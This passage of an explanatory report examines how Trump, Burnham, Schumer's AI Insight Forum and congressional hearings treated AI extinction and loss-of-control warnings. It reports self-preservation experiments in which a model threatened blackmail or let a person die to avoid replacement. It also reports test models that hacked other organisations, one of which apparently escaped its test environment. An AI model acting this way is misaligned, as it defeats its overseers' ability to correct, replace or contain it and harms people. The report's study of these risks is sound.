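The argument about China is the strongest of the three, but it concerns the drawbacks of acting on the warning, not whether the warning is true. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also raised concerns about AI the day before Trump's posts. He warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and singled out American models for their hacking capabilities.

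Amodei had described a swarm of agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trump responded to a different scenario, promising that robots would not march into American cities. None of his reported reasons addresses the Hugging Face attack. He also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the danger being a hoax. Trump relied on his own authority, much as Guterres and von der Leyen had relied on the signatories' authority without explaining how AI might cause extinction.

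His audience helps to explain the tone. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Many of them stood to lose money from a slowdown, and shares had fallen that morning. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a co-host of the podcast behind the summit, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu thinks Trump added his own grievances to this account and had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement.

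The midterm elections were also seven weeks away, and opposition to data centres had become an important campaign issue. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. By calling the warnings a hoax, he told his supporters which side to take on a question that had not yet divided clearly along party lines.

Despite the posts, Trump's government did not leave AI companies alone. He had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight on returning to office, but he issued a fuller one in June 2026, and his administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump said that he and the heads of several AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He could agree to such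 reviews without accepting the warnings about extinction.

By November Trump had softened his tone. CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the dangers were manageable and that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. He said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America a distant second, but he did not say what they would be, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026).

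This was a clear change from "hoax", and it came just after the midterms, when attacking Democrats over AI had become less useful. It differed much less from what Trump had said on 13 September, when he also allowed for guardrails and refused to slow down. His view of the race with China hardly changed.

### Burnham at the Liaison Committee

Burnham gave his warning on 30 November 2026, while answering questions from the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the other select committees. He had come with a prepared announcement. In his first answer, about the previous Friday's cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, he told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

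Liam Byrne asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement. Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had begun an inquiry into AI safety in October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had received the day before from the directors of the AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

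The letter concerns recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of the hearing, explains this as a feedback loop. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and better systems can do more of the research that produces the next ones. If people eventually drop out of the process, AI could improve faster than anyone can test it. The institute added that it is uncertain how far and how fast this will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

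Burnham read out the institute's doubts along with its warning. Its directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham was firmer in his own words. He said that the prospect of AI improving itself had come "a lot closer in recent months", and told the committee "We're at the tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The written statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said only that the world was "approaching" the tipping point.

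Some of his evidence concerned a different danger, AI-assisted cyber-attacks. He told the committee that organisations had reported more of these attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had involved AI tools. This evidence suggests that attackers are using AI more, but it doesn't show that AI is escaping human control. It probably still made the committee more willing to listen.

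Burnham was unusually open about his sources. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he told Byrne that some people in the labs thought intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried," he said (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Guterres and Sunak had also cited the developers' own fears. Burnham could also cite the judgement of a government institute that tests AI models, though the institute depends on the same companies for access to them.

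The policy predated the letter. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham announced in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, and that he presented Britain as an honest broker. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he argued at the time that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions. The day after the letter arrived, Downing Street had a press statement, four principles and a new Cabinet committee ready. As with Sunak's papers in 2023, officials supplied the published analysis after the prime minister had chosen the subject, though Burnham may have chosen it because of earlier private advice.

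He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. Its starting points are these:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and might work inside the companies.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

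Byrne said the principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier. Burnham did not mention the report when he set them out. He may have borrowed from it without naming it, but openness and outside checks are such common ideas in AI policy that he could have got them elsewhere.

Burnham's plans for Britain were narrower than the warning. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The bill he promised to pass concerns the cyber-security of essential services such as hospitals and power supplies, and does not limit how companies build AI. He also told the committee that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom".

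Burnham called his four principles "global guardrails" and credited the word to Trump, saying it was important for everyone to be "talking the same language". The G20 works by consensus, so the compact needs American agreement. Trump had accepted the word "guardrails" in his November interview, but he was talking about American measures that would keep the United States ahead of China, whereas Burnham was asking for international ones.

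## What happened when Senator Schumer asked experts for their p(doom)?

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, asked 17 experts for their p(doom), a probability that the extinction statement does not give. He asked in a closed meeting, the eighth of his nine AI Insight Forums.

### Why Schumer wanted forums as well as hearings

Schumer announced the forums in a June 2023 speech at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said Congress had long experience legislating on health care and defence but almost none on AI, and even experts were unsure which questions to ask. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), he thought hearings, with their opening statements and five-minute rounds of questions, would be too slow, because AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He wanted experts to argue with one another around a table and do "years of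 work in a matter of months", though the committees would still write the laws. He promised to invite sceptics, and his first list of topics included doomsday scenarios.

Schumer ran the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, issued the invitations and moderated the meetings. Their staff helped organise them, and some of their offices also had fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an outside programme. The senators later wrote that they had wanted a mix of AI developers and users, hardware and software suppliers, academics and civil society groups, but they didn't explain how they chose individual participants. More than 150 people took part.

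Critics objected to the secrecy from the start. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" and asked why the organisers had shut out the press, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). More than 65 senators came to the first forum but were not allowed to ask questions, although the format was supposed to improve on five-minute rounds of questioning. Schumer defended the closed sessions by saying that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Executives may well be franker in private, but outsiders then have to rely on senators' accounts of what was said.

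The guest list also drew complaints. About 60% of those at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, including Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Later forums were more mixed. Of the 108 people who attended the first six, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Fortune (2023) praised the series that December as a rare case of bipartisan agreement, but nobody had to vote on a bill, which makes agreement easier.

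### The question and the answers

The eighth forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a representative. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also attended, as did Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who ran his own investment fund. The other guests included a trade unionist, the head of a robot manufacturer, and specialists in biosecurity, voice security and China. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of it.

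Schumer opened by asking each of the 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for AGI. In *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, Axios cited a participant, who asked not to be named, as saying that answers were "all over the place" or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up but would not share his own number. The question is not in the published text of his opening statement, so it is publicly known only because people in the room talked to reporters.

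A few of them described their answers to Miller. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. His number was in double digits, but he saw little use in being more exact. He said the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, would not name a figure. She put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator, which suggests she thought it was very low.

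Russell rejected the question. He said doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people would decide what happened, not just forecast it as they do the weather.

He also said that a number of guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He concluded that their interests were determining their beliefs. This is one participant's account, and he named nobody. The guests' beliefs could also have led to their financial interests, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. MIRI has its own stake in the danger being real. Taken literally, an answer of zero means that no evidence could ever change the speaker's mind, so those who gave it probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about.

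### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Axios defined p(doom) as the probability of AGI being disastrous for humanity. "Disastrous" could mean that everyone dies, that people permanently lose control, or that a catastrophe kills millions and the rest recover. The definition gives no time span, so one person may be thinking of the next decade and another of the next thousand years. It also leaves unclear whether the estimate assumes that someone builds AGI, or that governments do nothing about it.

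Suppose that two imaginary guests, Ada and Ben, have exactly the same beliefs:

- There is a 50% chance that someone will build AGI within 20 years.
- If that happens, it is equally likely that governments will have strict safety rules in force or none.
- With strict rules, the chance of permanently losing control of AGI is 10%. Without them, it is 30%.
- Half of these losses of control would kill everyone, also within the 20 years.

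Ada thinks Schumer is asking how likely people are to lose control of AGI if someone builds it. She averages 10% and 30% and says 20%. Ben thinks Schumer is asking how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next 20 years. He multiplies 50%, 20% and 50% and says 5%. A listener would conclude that Ada was four times as worried as Ben, although they agree about everything.

Two people can also give the same p(doom) but disagree about the risk. One might say 10% because she thinks AGI is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of being fatal, while another thinks AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving but would certainly be fatal. The first might be content with better safety tests, while the second would want to stop anyone from building it.

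These figures illustrate Russell's objection. Strict rules cut Ada and Ben's risk of losing control from 30% to 10%, and senators are among the people who would write such rules. A senator most needs to know how much the rules would reduce the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. To answer Schumer, a guest had to guess what Congress would do.

The question had some value because it showed the senators within minutes that the experts disagreed widely, which the extinction statement, with its long list of signatories, does not show. But these 17 people were not a representative sample of any group, and several were experts in subjects that have little to do with forecasting AGI. Thirty seconds was also too short to explain what a number referred to.

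Bengio (2023) told the senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that catastrophic outcomes were "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". On the British intelligence scale, "remote" means 5% or less, but Bengio gave no sign of using that scale, and his phrase could cover almost any probability above 5%.

### Bourgon's and Omaar's written statements

The organisers had asked participants for statements of up to five pages in advance, and the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 of the 17 participants. The statements give a much better idea of what participants thought than their p(doom) numbers do.

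*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Bourgon wrote that when scientists automate a task such as chess, machines usually go well past human ability, and that the same should happen with science, persuasion and planning how to gain power. He argued that developers don't understand how their systems work, because they grow them through training instead of designing each part. As a result, nobody knows how to make an AI system want what people want, a problem known as alignment. A more capable system with different goals could destroy humanity without being hostile, much as people have wiped out other species.

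He concluded that extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. This is compatible with his p(doom) "somewhere in the double digits", though it sounds more confident. The written claim assumes that developers go ahead without a solution, while the spoken number could allow for the chance that someone stops them. He also said that present-day systems were not an existential threat.

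The step from chess to gaining power is the most doubtful part of the argument. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can practise taking over the world that way. He proposed a federal office that could license the most advanced AI, a registry of advanced chips, and a global coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Armed forces would not be exempt. He admitted that this would be hard to achieve.

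In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar first criticised the phrase "God-like AI", which came from Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay. She thought that religious metaphors conveyed a story more than facts and made the subject needlessly polarising. People had described the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in similar terms, fearing that it would swallow the Earth. It did not, and she argued that stopping physics research to avoid that possibility would have been a mistake.

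The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists had good independent grounds for confidence. For billions of years, cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. There is no comparable evidence from nature about superintelligence. Omaar herself wrote that research on AI safety was still at an early stage, unlike climate science. Her complaint about religious language also doesn't apply to Bourgon's argument, since he used none.

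But Omaar wrote that policymakers still had to contend with the possibility of existential harm, because they could not know which experts were right. She defined such harm more carefully than Schumer had in his question, as harm that would annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Accidents, misuse or a disturbance of the nuclear balance might cause it, she wrote. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, devise tests for it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it.

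Her institute would be cheap, and people could support it whatever their p(doom). But it would raise the alarm only once AGI existed. Bourgon expected people to lose control soon after that, so in his view the alarm would come too late.

### Schumer's opening and closing statements

In the published text of his opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer said he wanted to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and did not want to cause panic. He cited the pause letter, describing its signatories and demand clearly enough to count as a named citation. He also said some people were trying to build an AI so powerful that we would see it as a "digital god". This counts as an unnamed borrowing because he put the phrase in quotation marks without giving a source. Omaar's statement complained about this kind of language.

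Schumer then asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. He considered AI more dangerous than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. This was sensible, though a p(doom) given in thirty seconds was hardly more concrete than those comparisons. The request also ruled out something close to the extinction statement's comparison with nuclear war.

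Schumer ended the meeting with four points he thought everyone could agree on, according to *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023). He said that AI could do great good or great harm, that open-source developers could help with safety if the leading companies were more open, and that guardrails were necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. He also said that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly.

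Probably not everyone agreed with that. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) refers to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in its heading, and some guests had apparently put the risk at zero. A sceptic could support the research without accepting the reason for it. Schumer's staff may also have drafted the points before the discussion.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, Axios reported. He did not say who they were, or whether they doubted that AGI would come soon or thought people could control it. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees described a clear divide, so his remark can't have applied to everyone there. The views he heard also depended on whom the senators had invited. Russell told Miller he was a little surprised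 that they had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk.

Young told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a vocabulary to describe them and a method to measure them.

### What the Senate roadmap kept

On 15 May 2024 the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in a 31-page document, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They retitled the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", although doomsday scenarios still appear in the introduction and the meeting summary. They wrote that participants' concern about catastrophic and existential risks had "varied substantially", which is more accurate than Schumer's closing statement, but they did not mention p(doom) or any of the numbers. They also recorded that several participants wanted Congress to keep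 dealing with existing harms, partly because this would better prepare it for long-term ones.

The participants' larger proposals mostly became subjects for committees to study.

| Proposal at the forum | Closest recommendation in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| License frontier AI (Bourgon), or make developers prove that a system is safe before full training and release (Bengio) | Companies should test their systems and not release those that fall short of industry standards. Committees should work out when to require testing before release |
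| Register advanced chips and monitor the large clusters that use them (Bourgon) | Committees should look into the feasibility of security mechanisms on high-end chips |
| Create an institute to define and detect AGI (Omaar) | Committees should define AGI better, with help from experts |
| Speed up research on alignment (Schumer) | Committees should develop legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities. Congress should fund the US AI Safety Institute |

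The roadmap was far more specific about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, a figure from an earlier national commission. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in it, and Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of its lack of detail. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was glad that it at least recognised the risks from AGI (Tegmark, 2024, *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*).

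That recognition comes in one paragraph of the roadmap's national security section. The senators wrote that there was great uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition of it. They asked committees to define it, assess "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and then design a policy to match. This is a better question than the one Schumer had put to his guests, because it separates two estimates that a p(doom) combines. But the roadmap set no deadline, and *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) listed the paragraph under areas for further study, not new legislation.

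## Which AI futures do members of Congress bring up in hearings, and how often?

Members of Congress have raised the dangers of advanced AI in public hearings since May 2023, but in the best-documented hearings they have spent more time on jobs, elections, energy and China. At a June 2025 hearing that commentators praised for taking AGI seriously, four of the 14 members who spoke raised loss of control, while 11 mentioned China.

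### Blumenthal's question to Altman

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, nearly seven months before Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said in his own words that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work.

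Blumenthal returned to this when he questioned Altman. He quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The quotation comes from a 2015 blog post. This is a named citation because Blumenthal named the author, though he gave no title or date. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

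Blumenthal's reading hardly fits the words he had just quoted, since mass unemployment would not end humanity's existence. Altman answered the point about jobs without correcting him, calling GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and predicting that future jobs would be better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, but he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

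The next five senators to ask questions raised other futures. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had wondered in his opening statement whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In his questions, he cited a paper on using language models to predict public opinion, reading out its title and authors, which was a fuller citation than Blumenthal had given when he raised the end of humanity. Hawley asked what would happen when campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to influence voters.

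Dick Durbin feared that Congress would repeat the mistakes it made with social media. Marsha Blackburn wanted to know who would pay musicians whose songs had trained the models. Amy Klobuchar raised false information about polling places and the decline of local newspapers. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools, and he asked whether a drone could choose its own target. According to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), Chris Coons worried that Chinese models would promote a pro-China point of view. Several of these futures extend harms that senators already knew from social media, and none requires a machine smarter than people.

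The subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony, looking for ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted. Leach identifies three: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it so that American values prevail. Senators also raised hopeful scenarios, such as curing cancer and slowing climate change.

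Leach's evidence of industry influence is uneven. For example, Cory Booker and an executive from Nvidia both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said so two hearings before the executive testified. The study is more convincing on how belief in inevitability affected the debate. At the second hearing, Blumenthal said a pause in AI development was not going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush, though he also thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away".

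Leach does not count how often anyone expressed each idea. Loss of control is not among the three themes, but senators may still have mentioned it often. The study was about the industry's assumptions, so it might not have singled out a fear that academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both witnesses at the second hearing, did much to spread.

### The June 2025 hearing, member by member

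Fourteen members spoke at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing on 25 June 2025, according to the committee's transcript. The table below gives the subject that took up most of each member's remarks, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. Members count as raising loss of control if they described AI escaping, resisting or outrunning human control, whether or not they used that phrase.

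| Member | Main subject | Raised loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling and export controls | No |
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Chinese AI models and chips | Yes, a "rogue AI army" |
| Carson (D) | Propaganda and deepfakes | No |
| LaHood (R) | Whether to stop states from regulating AI | No |
| Dunn (R) | Models that blackmail or deceive people | Yes, a model resisting shutdown |
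| Moulton (D) | Rules at home and abroad | No |
| Johnson (R) | Winning the race, and where to put data centres | No |
| Torres (D) | Energy | No |
| Hinson (R) | China's copying of American AI | No |
| Brown (D) | Jobs and training | No |
| Nunn (R) | China's military and commercial AI | No |
| Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets and the cost of infrastructure | Yes, a state losing control of its AI |
| Moran (R) | Winning the race, and energy | Yes, AI that does its own research |
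| Khanna (D) | Jobs and safety testing | No |

Nine of the 14 spoke mainly about China, chips, energy or jobs. Two Democrats and two Republicans raised loss of control, but only Neal Dunn made it his main subject. That count of four could reasonably be anything from three to six. A stricter count would leave out Dunn, because he never spoke of "control", and a looser one would add Seth Moulton, who wanted limits on AI "at the extremes", and Dusty Johnson, who said the testimony had probably frightened many members.

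A keyword search would give a misleading answer. Four members mentioned AGI or superintelligence, but they were not the same four who raised loss of control. Ritchie Torres talked about superintelligence without suggesting that anyone might lose control of it, while Nathaniel Moran used neither term but described AI that people could not control.

Dunn and Krishnamoorthi both cited experiments by Anthropic. Dunn asked about one in which the company had its Claude model act as an assistant at a fictional firm and read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn stressed that this was only an experiment and asked whether he should be worried. Jack Clark, Anthropic's witness, said no, because companies do such research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. His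 doubt was reasonable, since publishing research on a dangerous behaviour does not remove the behaviour. Clark sounded less reassuring later, when he told Moran that nobody would want a model that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor.

Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about a second test, in which a model let a fictional man die rather than let him replace it. Clark confirmed the result but said the circumstances were extreme.

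Mark Beall (2025) had described two separate races in his testimony, one against China and one towards superintelligence, but Torres treated them as the same race. Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else, and he asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought it was only partly right, because private companies had begun the work on AI, but he agreed that the United States needed to secure the energy and computing power.

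Torres then spent most of his remaining time on energy. He said China had added eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, and criticised a budget bill that would repeal most clean energy tax credits. Democrats had reasons unrelated to superintelligence to defend those credits. Other members also linked AI to their own causes. Zach Nunn, who called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation, promoted his bill for a government AI strategy, and Shontel Brown asked for more apprenticeships.

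Jill Tokuda understood Beall's warning about superintelligence as he meant it. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether that could lead to an independent AI that every country would have to deal with. She had spent most of her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she had to request written answers. She also told Beall that his testimony made clear superintelligence was one of the largest "existential threats". Beall did not say "existential" in his opening statement, but the word is in his written testimony, which Tokuda or her staff had probably read.

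Moran said that AI systems would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". But he asked for a red line that China must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors, which would be true in any country. Moran agreed and ended by saying that America had to win the race.

No member named a published scenario, not even "AI 2027", which Vance had mentioned a month earlier. Tokuda came closest to citing a scenario about superintelligence by name when referring to Beall's testimony. Members did name other sources, including a film, Clark's newsletter, Anthropic's experiments, an economist's research on taxing labour and an op-ed that Moulton had written himself.

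### Was it an awakening?

Commentators who worry about AGI were delighted by the hearing. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, described a level of awareness at the hearing that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, called it the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted Wildeford approvingly but went through the hearing member by member and concluded that most of the talk was about beating China.

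The count is closer to Mowshowitz's view. Transformer mentioned seven of the 14 members who spoke, including all four who raised loss of control. It also quoted Johnson's remark that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. But in the transcript, Johnson soon adds "We have got to win" and then asks whether too much concern for safety would slow America down. He was clearly alarmed, though perhaps more about China winning than about loss of control.

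Transformer acknowledged the focus on China and the danger of wishful thinking. It also recalled a similar moment in the spring of 2023, but argued that the new interest seemed more grounded and durable. One hearing can't establish that. To show that Congress had changed, someone would have to do the same count of members who raised loss of control in earlier hearings.

Testimony from Beall and Clark probably prompted some of the members' concern, but Krishnamoorthi played his film clip before any witness testified and was already working on his AGI Safety Act. Members from both parties were at least willing to talk about loss of control in front of a committee devoted to competition with China.

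### The roundtable of April 2026 and the hacking incidents

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Representative Dave Min posted on his website, says the discussion turned "toward the existential". That description fit one question in particular, when Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank ITIF, said he didn't think AI was going to kill people, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

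The report describes remarks by seven other members. James Walkinshaw was worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons about pornographic images of real people. Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and its effects on energy and the climate. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress did not deal with the challenges AI creates, and Maxwell Frost predicted that without safeguards the house would be "on fire" in ten years. Eric Burlison, by contrast, said one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

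John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had decided that the action was immoral. An AI that overruled its commanders in this way would be out of their control, but most people who warn about loss of control fear a system with no scruples.

Only one of the eight members asked about destruction, although the headline referred to "fears of 'destruction'". This count is weaker than one made from a transcript because reporters choose the most striking remarks, and they were more likely to include Crane's question than a routine one about procurement.

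By the summer of 2026, members could cite actual events. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The office cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models they were testing had hacked other organisations, and noted that OpenAI's had reportedly escaped its test environment. These incidents did not show that people had permanently lost control, but they were harder to dismiss as fiction than the examples from a year earlier, when Krishnamoorthi had used a film clip and Dunn had cited a staged experiment.

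The autonomous cyberattacks also affected what Congress talked about. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported in September that OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and had contacted a number of congressional offices to urge members to act. A member who brought up the attacks that autumn might therefore have been responding to the news, the lobbying, or both.

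### What researchers have counted

No published study seems to measure how often legislators cite AI scenarios, but several have counted related things.

The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States and Britain. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that contained words connected with AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. To test the method, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand, and the model agreed on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of cases.

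Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of those that connected AI with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches connecting the two went from about one in 520 of all speeches to one in 170. When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to encourage and invest in AI, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and only 2.3% were to compensate people who lost out.

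This suggests that Blumenthal's worry about jobs became more common. It doesn't show that legislators talk about jobs more than extinction, because Chueri and Törnberg did not code for extinction, loss of control or the race with China. They also studied only floor debates in lower houses, which leaves out the Senate and all committee hearings. The study does give a rough upper limit for floor debates. If fewer than 2% of speeches are about AI, even fewer must cite an AI scenario, at least on average across the 33 parliaments.

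Older counts are cruder. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, called the Congress of 2019 to 2021 the most AI-focused in history, with more than three times as many mentions of AI as the previous one. It counted mentions in legislation, committee reports and reports by Congress's research service, which published 243 of them, so the total partly reflects how much the research service published. Under one of the report's counting rules, the abbreviation "AI" doesn't count, and an event counts once however many people mention AI at it, so the June 2025 hearing would count at most once.

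*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, addresses the question more directly. Its author used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements on AI, and another to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how far China shaped their views. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, qualified as "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI matters. They included Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, who also worried about safety, and Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who did not discuss existential risk. The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members.

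The author warned that the scores were subjective and noisy, and nobody appears to have checked them against human judgement, as Chueri and Törnberg did with theirs. The post also covers all kinds of public statements, so it may count members who have mentioned AGI on a podcast but never in a hearing. Still, the June 2025 transcript is consistent with the post's finding that both parties were "fixated on China" while few members took AGI seriously in public.

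### Why memorable hearings mislead

A fair estimate of what members of Congress say about AI has to include less memorable hearings as well as those in which somebody quotes a warning about the end of humanity or plays a clip from *The Matrix*. In December 2025, for instance, Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee how AI tools could help Congress consult constituents about legislation. A newsletter about AGI would have little reason to quote that testimony.

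Judging only from memorable hearings can greatly overstate how often members raise a scenario. Suppose that Congress holds 50 hearings on AI in a year, with 14 members speaking at each. Four members raise loss of control at each of two hearings, and nobody raises it at the other 48. The rate across all the hearings is 8 of 700 member appearances, or about 1%, but someone who had read only about those two hearings would put it at 29%. The actual number of hearings where members raise loss of control is unknown, so the actual rate could be well above 1%.

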